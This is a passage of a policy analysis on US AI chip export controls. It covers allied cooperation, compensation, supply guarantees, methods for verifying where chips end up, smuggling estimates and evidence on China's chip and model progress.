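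American export law already included a similar rule. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law can treat this as an export to the colleague's country. A company can check the passports of a few hundred engineers much more easily than those of millions of users who reach a model through other companies' software.

Partners should worry most about how quickly they could lose access to American AI models. If the United States stops chip sales to Japan, the chips already there keep working, and Japan has months or years to respond. But if an American company switches off a model, a Japanese hospital that uses it loses the service at once. Brookings recommends that middle powers make their software easy to move between models and keep open-weight models as a fallback. The fallback may be less capable, but the US government cannot switch off a copy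 running in Japan.

The episode is still limited evidence that the United States is hostile to its partners, because Americans lost access as well and the government lifted the controls. Officials seem instead to have written a rule without working out how a company could follow it. That is only partly reassuring, because partners had no more warning than a deliberate cutoff would have given them.

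### Partners complain and still comply

American officials can reply that partners have objected to almost every control and then adopted most of what Washington wanted. Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023 and tightened the rules later. The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026, five months after the tariff threat over Greenland. Brookings, which wants middle powers to be more independent, concedes that they still follow Washington by default despite growing suspicion. Some Dutch critics complain that their government has yielded to pressure for years.

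This is good evidence that distrust alone will not break up the coalition. Partners rely on American military protection and have nowhere else to buy most advanced chips. But much of what they have accepted required little sacrifice. The EU gave up almost nothing by signing the Pax Silica Declaration, and the Dutch rules of 2023 left ASML free to earn more than a third of its revenue in China the following year. Partners' willingness to bear a much larger loss is untested, and the Dutch government's campaign against the MATCH Act suggests that they may be nearing the limit of what they will accept.

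Distrust also makes partners cooperate more slowly or less fully. A government can adopt a control several months late, interpret it narrowly, or assign few inspectors to it without openly defying Washington. It can also invest in alternatives, as Europe and Japan are doing, though the draft American letter against "duplicative initiatives" could make that riskier. In the two-supplier example, B may stop selling because A threatens it, but B will not look hard for companies that cheat.

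### Compensation

Park argues that Washington has to acknowledge and offset the uneven costs of its controls if it wants allies to keep cooperating. Offsetting them in full would be expensive. At its average gross margin of 52.8%, ASML alone would have made about €5 billion of gross profit on its Chinese sales in 2025, more than twenty times the $250 million planned for the Pax Silica Fund.

Compensating ASML for lost Chinese sales would be hard to defend politically. The company made a net profit of €9.6 billion in 2025, and American taxpayers would not see why it needed their money. The amount would also be hard to calculate, because partners should not compensate a company for customers it was going to lose anyway. ASML already expected its Chinese sales to fall sharply in 2026, and China now requires its factories to buy more domestic equipment.

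Partners could offer suppliers benefits that cost less than direct payments. The United States could exempt partners' chipmaking equipment from tariffs as long as those partners kept export controls equivalent to its own. Governments that subsidise new chip factories could place early orders for machines that suppliers can no longer sell to China. Direct payments make more sense for smaller suppliers, which have fewer other customers. These payments should shrink each year so that companies have a reason to find new customers.

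### A joint response to coercion

Partners could also promise to help any member that China punishes for adopting an agreed control. Since 2023, EU law has allowed the bloc to respond to economic coercion with tariffs and other restrictions, but it covers only EU members. A wider promise would be harder to keep because each government would prefer that another take the risk of confronting Beijing.

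Material help is more credible than counter-tariffs because it costs less and does not invite another round of retaliation. Partners could lend a member gallium from their stocks, buy goods that China refuses, or give its companies priority at their factories. In the Nexperia affair, a supply of simple transistors would have helped carmakers more than statements did. Partners would have to find such weak points in advance and pay for spare capacity, even though it would look wasteful until a crisis came.

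The promise would also need to cover punishment that China attributes to something other than chips. China punished Japan over remarks about Taiwan, and it could easily give some other reason for punishing a country that had just tightened export controls. Companies might not be able to wait for proof that the controls were the real reason, so partners should release emergency supplies before settling that question.

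A clause that applied only to China would not cover tariffs like those Trump threatened over Greenland. The United States is unlikely to sign an agreement that lets its partners jointly retaliate against it. It might accept a narrower promise not to use tariffs or chip licences against members in disputes unrelated to export controls.

### Guaranteed supply

Partners that give up sales could ask for firm access to American chips and models in return. The guarantee would have little value unless it bound the government as well as the company. The US government could promise not to cut off existing customers in partner countries without, say, 90 days' notice, except if there was evidence of diversion or an immediate danger. The June directive would have broken such a promise unless officials could show an emergency.

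A president can quickly withdraw an ordinary regulation, so partners would prefer a guarantee that Congress has written into law. Even then, the exception for emergencies would be open to abuse. Brookings therefore also proposes practical protections, including diversified purchasing, stocks of equipment and reciprocal commitments. It notes that American companies also depend on European optics, Japanese materials and Korean memory. Reciprocal guarantees could make this mutual dependence explicit without anyone threatening to use it.

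### Consultation and expiry dates

Consultation is the least demanding remedy. If BIS had discussed the affiliates rule with the Dutch government for two months before issuing it, both governments could have considered which European companies it would affect and what China might do. Public notice would lead Chinese buyers to rush to order goods about to be controlled, as they did in 2023, but governments can limit this by consulting in private. They would also need an exception for emergencies, with a duty to explain the decision to partners within a few days. BIS would have to rebuild its staff to have people available for these consultations.

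Expiry dates would help ministers defend export controls at home. A Dutch minister could tell parliament that the limits on ASML would end after three years unless the Netherlands agreed to renew them. The renewal review would also force officials to drop controls on machines that China had learned to make itself. Opponents can fairly object that, with a published date, Chinese companies would know how long they had to wait and lobbyists would have a date to target.

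A fixed end would also bring back the problem in the example. If A and B know that the agreement will end in three years, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the last year, and each then has less reason to cooperate in the year before. The partners would do better to review the agreement every two or three years, well before it expires, and normally renew it. The two-month extensions between Washington and Beijing are too short, because a toolmaker that needs a year or more to build and deliver a machine cannot plan around them.

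## Checking compliance and measuring results

Partners can review an agreement sensibly only if they know where the chips have gone and how the controls have affected China. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told senators that he believed smuggling was happening. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) argues that Nvidia's business never depended on knowing where its chips ended up. In its 2025 financial year, for example, the company billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but sent less than 2% of its shipments there.

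### Five ways to check

| Method | What it can detect | Cost | Whose help it needs | What partners fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-user statements | False claims about the buyer or the purpose, if someone checks them | Low | Exporters and buyers | American exporters learning who owns their companies and what they plan |
| Inspections after delivery | Chips missing on the day of the visit | High, mostly for staff and travel | Site operators and the host government | Foreign officials inside sensitive data centres |
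| Shared shipment records | Chips that leave one country and never officially reach the next | Moderate | Customs services and every seller in the chain | Rivals seeing prices and customers |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Restricted companies that rent chips | Moderate, rising with the number of customers | Cloud companies and their resellers | Washington seeing who rents computing power, and how much |
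| Chips that report their location | Chips that cannot show they are where they should be | Low per chip once the system works | Chip designers and data-centre operators | Hidden tracking or remote shutdown |

Buyers sign an end-user statement saying who will use the chips, where and for what. A smuggler will sign a false one, so somebody has to compare it with other evidence. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends checking the stated use against company records and searching corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies. A small trading company that ordered thousands of servers would then stand out. These checks work before a sale but don't show where the chips go afterwards.

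Cloud companies can make similar checks on their customers. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access in effect requires this, since an operator has to find out who its customers are and who owns them. Knowing their identity and how much they rent is enough, so the operator does not have to read what they compute. Partners could further limit American access to the records by having their own regulators keep them and answer questions from BIS about particular customers.

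### The record of supercomputer inspections

The United States relied on inspections in the 1990s, when its companies sold fast computers to countries it did not trust. China allowed no checks after delivery until 1998, McLoughlin and Fergusson report. By then a Sun Microsystems computer had turned up at a military research institute in Changsha, allegedly after a Hong Kong distributor sold it without a licence. The computer went back to the United States. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to put 16 IBM computers in the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Washington demanded their return, but after two years of talks it accepted their transfer to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

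From late 1997, American law required officials to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to countries such as China and Russia, although later changes raised the threshold. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official testified that the backlog had reached about 700 inspections, some of them for machines no longer advanced enough to control. He also said that Chinese authorities had refused access to advanced computers with possible military uses. The Clinton administration had said that visiting every site, whatever the buyer's business, would waste inspectors' time, and that no country would accept unannounced visits.

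Inspectors of AI chips could avoid part of this problem by choosing sites by risk, adding some at random, and dropping older chips from the list. Access to the sites is harder to secure. A host government has the most reason to grant it before the chips arrive, so partners should make it a condition of the import licence.

A shortage of staff is the other constraint. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for BIS for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar thinks this would not be enough. She suggests using inspections mainly for high-risk exports and letting accredited private auditors do some of them. Partners might accept an auditor from their own country more easily than an American official. Video tours are cheaper than inspections, but an operator could stage them or use AI to fake the footage.

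### Comparing shipment records

A count of chips is far more useful if the inspector knows how many the company bought. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia staff found about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Investigators can then look for the other 50,000 or so, though the gap does not show that those chips went to China.

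Customs services can compare records in the same way to find gaps that neither country could find from its own figures. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices Epoch AI uses for one large American case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may come from ordinary servers or from the two countries classifying goods differently.

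*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, proposes a central registry that records where each chip should be. Every seller and reseller would have to report to it, so it would contain the customer lists of competing companies. Partner governments would be more willing to join if they ran the registry together and each could search it only for a stated investigation.

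### Chips that report their location

Software can estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less shows that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away, as long as nobody has copied the key. A server in Singapore could not receive a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, in less than 26 milliseconds.

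A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may have moved or the network may be busy. A chip in a warehouse or shipping container does not reply at all. The method therefore produces leads that an inspector has to follow up.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, assessed ways to check a chip's location, judging them on accuracy, security, repeatability and whether anyone can verify the result. Only timed signals and physical inspections passed. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that his team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. CSET still warns that timed signals have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

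IAPS estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", probably because it considers a whole system with servers, reporting and follow-up inspections. Either cost is small compared with the billions of dollars' worth of chips in the known smuggling cases.

Location checks also don't show who is using a chip remotely. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with links to China. The processor would pass a location check in both cases, so these checks cannot replace cloud companies' checks on their customers.

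Partners and Beijing also worry that the chips might report more than their location. After the American proposals appeared, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, and the company replied that they contain no kill switches or backdoors, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Verifying location by timing a chip's reply to a server requires neither. But Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that American authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments, which makes such assurances harder to believe. CSET recommends that an independent body certified by BIS run the servers. Partners would have more reason to trust that body if they helped choose it and could inspect its software.

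### The American bills

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who is not a lawyer, points out that the department could choose "periodic" inspections, which operators might anticipate.

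The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed inspections, timed signals and certificates from companies with American headquarters. If the final law keeps that list, Amazon could certify its own chips in Singapore, while a Singaporean competitor would need inspectors or tracking software. The November rule already makes a similar distinction.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

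Supporters of the Chip Security Act may be promising partners too much. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring them. A partner that wants a firm guarantee would need stronger wording.

The House defence bill now includes the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over rented computing, is not one of these three. The House passed it separately in January 2026, but for now the controls on remote access rest on the November rule. In May the Senate unanimously passed a bill to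 reward people who report chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026).

### How many chips have reached China

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000–800,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

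Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much AI compute had been smuggled into China. The first added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second estimated the number of sellers in China and how much each sold, which gave 700,000. The final estimate is a weighted blend of the two.

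The results depend heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators find. Epoch AI guesses that this share is about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose the known cases amounted to 200,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be 400,000 if investigators had found half of it and 2 million if they had found a tenth.

Agreement among the three estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them draw on the first. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, built the original model. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figure to 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged a typical seller's volume, all three estimates contain the same error.

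Random inspections would give partners a better estimate of the share of exported chips that are missing, without relying on guesses about how many smugglers escape notice. If inspectors looked for 400 exported chips chosen at random and could not find 5% of them, the true share would probably be within about two percentage points of that. Missing chips tend to come from the same few companies, so a real survey would need a larger sample spread over many sites.

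### Enforcement in partner countries

People who divert chips usually exploit the length of the supply chain. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, often in several countries, and each sale gives someone a chance to redirect it. American investigators cannot search a warehouse in another country without help from that country's government.

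In the best-known case outside the United States, Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. Epoch AI estimates that the servers cost $390 million and contained about 15,600 H100-equivalents. Singapore does not see itself as bound to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but lying to a supplier is a crime there whatever the product. Fraud law therefore gives partners a way to help even where their export laws differ from Washington's. Malaysia went further in July 2025 and began requiring a permit to re-export American AI chips.

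The largest case is American but also involves shipments between other countries. Prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth as reaching China, all in April and May 2025. In a much smaller case, a plea agreement covers 1,776 H100-equivalents believed to have reached China. Megaspeed, the company with the unexplained gap in Malaysia, is under scrutiny, but the allegations against it are unproven. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, has since traced the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer, apparently Megaspeed, and mapped purchases by Chinese universities.

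The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of success because it rises both when smuggling grows and when investigators get better at finding it. The resale price of banned chips is more informative. Epoch AI puts it at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price in some cases, which suggests that enforcement makes chips more expensive in China even when it does not keep them out. Falling resale prices would suggest that enforcement was weakening, unless buyers had found good legal alternatives.

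### China's chips and computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, while CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will have 50% of China's AI chip market this year. Both figures can be true because Nvidia sells most of its chips outside China. The domestic share also rises when Beijing keeps foreign chips out, even if Chinese factories make no more than before.

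Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's can mislead in the other direction. If Nvidia's output grows 3.3-fold a year, as world capacity has in recent years, it will be about 11 times as large after two years. Huawei could then nearly triple its production and still see the percentage drop from 4% to 1%, which Epoch AI thinks possible by 2028. A government that cares about China's relative position would call this success, but 1% of a much larger total may still be enough for a particular military use.

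Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, so output at the Chinese memory maker CXMT will be a better guide to Huawei's prospects than new processor announcements.

China's toolmakers have made uneven progress. CSET found that in 2025 they gained market share in deposition, etching, cleaning and ion implantation (which changes silicon's electrical properties), but lithography remained among their weakest areas. They lost share in all the main types of equipment for assembling, testing and packaging chips.

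Estimates of China's total compute also depend on what they count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about 14% of its world total of 20 million. This share is higher than the 10% in Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the new rule on remote access works, ChinaTalk's figure should fall towards Epoch AI's.

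### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap is small on general benchmarks. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and that gap may matter more to a government worried about attacks on its networks. DeepSeek's R1 was about four months behind in January 2025, so the gap has not obviously widened after nearly two more years of export controls.

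Judging by compute alone, the gap should be much larger. The United States has received about seven times as much compute as China since 2022. By Egan's estimate of how fast compute needs fall, that would put Chinese developers about 23 months behind, assuming leading developers in both countries use the same share of their national total.

Part of the difference probably comes from copying. Researchers can read published methods, and a developer can train its model on the answers of a better one (distillation). *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a November CNBC report that tighter chip access combined with limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027. Smuggled and rented chips also contribute, as does the division of American compute among several competing companies.

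The model gap is also a narrow test of chip controls. It compares only the best model each side has published and does not show how many people or machines each country can serve. A developer with few chips may match a rival's benchmark score but still have to limit its customers or run fewer AI agents on its own research. Governments should track the price and supply of computing in China alongside the model rankings.

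### What the controls cost companies

The best-known study of American suppliers is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han et al., 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It compared companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar companies that were unaffected. The affected suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank lending also fell. They cut ties even with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

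The $130 billion reflects a change in investors' expectations rather than money spent, and the AI boom has since made many chip companies far more valuable. Some losses are easier to see, such as the $4.5 billion charge Nvidia took for unsold H20 chips and supply commitments after the licence requirement of April 2025. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that such costs are acceptable only if controls are targeted and accompanied by sustained investment in American innovation, because controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting lead.

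Partner companies' losses are harder to isolate because Chinese buyers stockpiled equipment before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect, which at first raised those companies' sales. A fair estimate for ASML would compare its actual sales with what it would have sold without controls, allowing for sales it would have lost anyway as China learned to make its own machines.

Selling chips to China can also delay chips for American buyers. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of the more powerful B200s, because both use the same scarce memory. The United States would then lose 1.7 times the computing power that China gained. The estimate holds only while memory makers cannot expand production and American buyers want every B200 they can get.

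### Two readings of the evidence

Supporters of controls believe that China is short of advanced chips and would have even fewer if partners acted together. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are among the most powerful tools the United States has. Huawei's small output, the weakness of Chinese lithography and the high prices for smuggled chips all fit this view. Even the Chinese analysts Tao quotes accept that tighter controls could limit access to advanced computing.

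Critics think the shortage is creating the competitor that the controls were meant to prevent. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reports on a study that reached this conclusion. Chipmaking tools offer some support, since Chinese companies gained share in deposition and etching, where foreign controls are extensive, and lost share in assembly and testing, where controls are much lighter. Lithography, the most tightly controlled step, does not fit this pattern, although it is also the hardest to copy.

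Beijing's plans complicate the critics' case. China adopted a national semiconductor policy in 2014, eight years before the American chip controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Between 2014 and 2025 it expanded capacity for older chips four times as fast as world demand grew, even though the controls mostly did not cover those chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that relaxing the controls to allow H200 sales helps Chinese developers in the short term but does not change China's drive to replace American technology.

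The two effects can also occur in sequence. Suppose, for illustration, that China would import 5 million H100-equivalents a year without controls and 1 million with them. Chinese factories start at 500,000 a year and increase output by 50% a year without controls, or by 80% with them. Controls would then reduce the compute China adds each year until the fifth year after they began, and its total until the seventh. If China's imports would have grown without controls, both dates would be later.

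Whether the controls are worthwhile then depends partly on which years matter most. Someone who expects AI to transform military power before 2030 will value a few years of scarcity, while someone more worried about who leads the chip industry in 2040 may think the drawbacks outweigh that benefit. Better data could show how long the scarcity lasts, but it cannot settle that disagreement.

### The missing comparison

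Nobody can observe how China's AI industry would have developed without export controls. Researchers also cannot simply compare the years before and after October 2022, because the AI boom began at almost the same time and multiplied China's demand for chips. American policy has also changed repeatedly. At one point Washington licensed chips even for companies that the Pentagon lists as backed by China's military, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing has kept out most of the licensed chips, so if Chinese developers fall behind next year, their own government's import policy may be as much to blame as American controls.

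Comparisons between products are more promising. If controls speed up self-reliance, Chinese companies should gain ground faster in controlled products than in similar uncontrolled ones. Several other findings would also help:

| What to watch | If controls mainly slow China | If they mainly speed up self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's high-bandwidth memory | Output stays far below what Huawei needs | Output catches up with demand within a few years |
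| Chinese chipmaking tools | Gains are no faster where controls are strict | Gains are fastest where controls are strict, eventually including lithography |
| Price of computing in China | Stays well above the world price | Falls towards the world price |
| Chinese buyers when both governments allow imports | Buy as many foreign chips as they can | Keep buying Chinese chips by choice |
| Advanced factories after foreign servicing stops | Output falls and stays down | Output falls, then recovers with Chinese tools and parts |

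The MATCH Act could be the clearest test so far, because it would stop servicing and tighten partners' controls within a short period. Partners would learn most from it if they recorded Chinese output and prices before the act took effect and published their predictions for each row. They would also have to share their estimates, since Dutch, Japanese and Korean companies each see a different part of the Chinese market.
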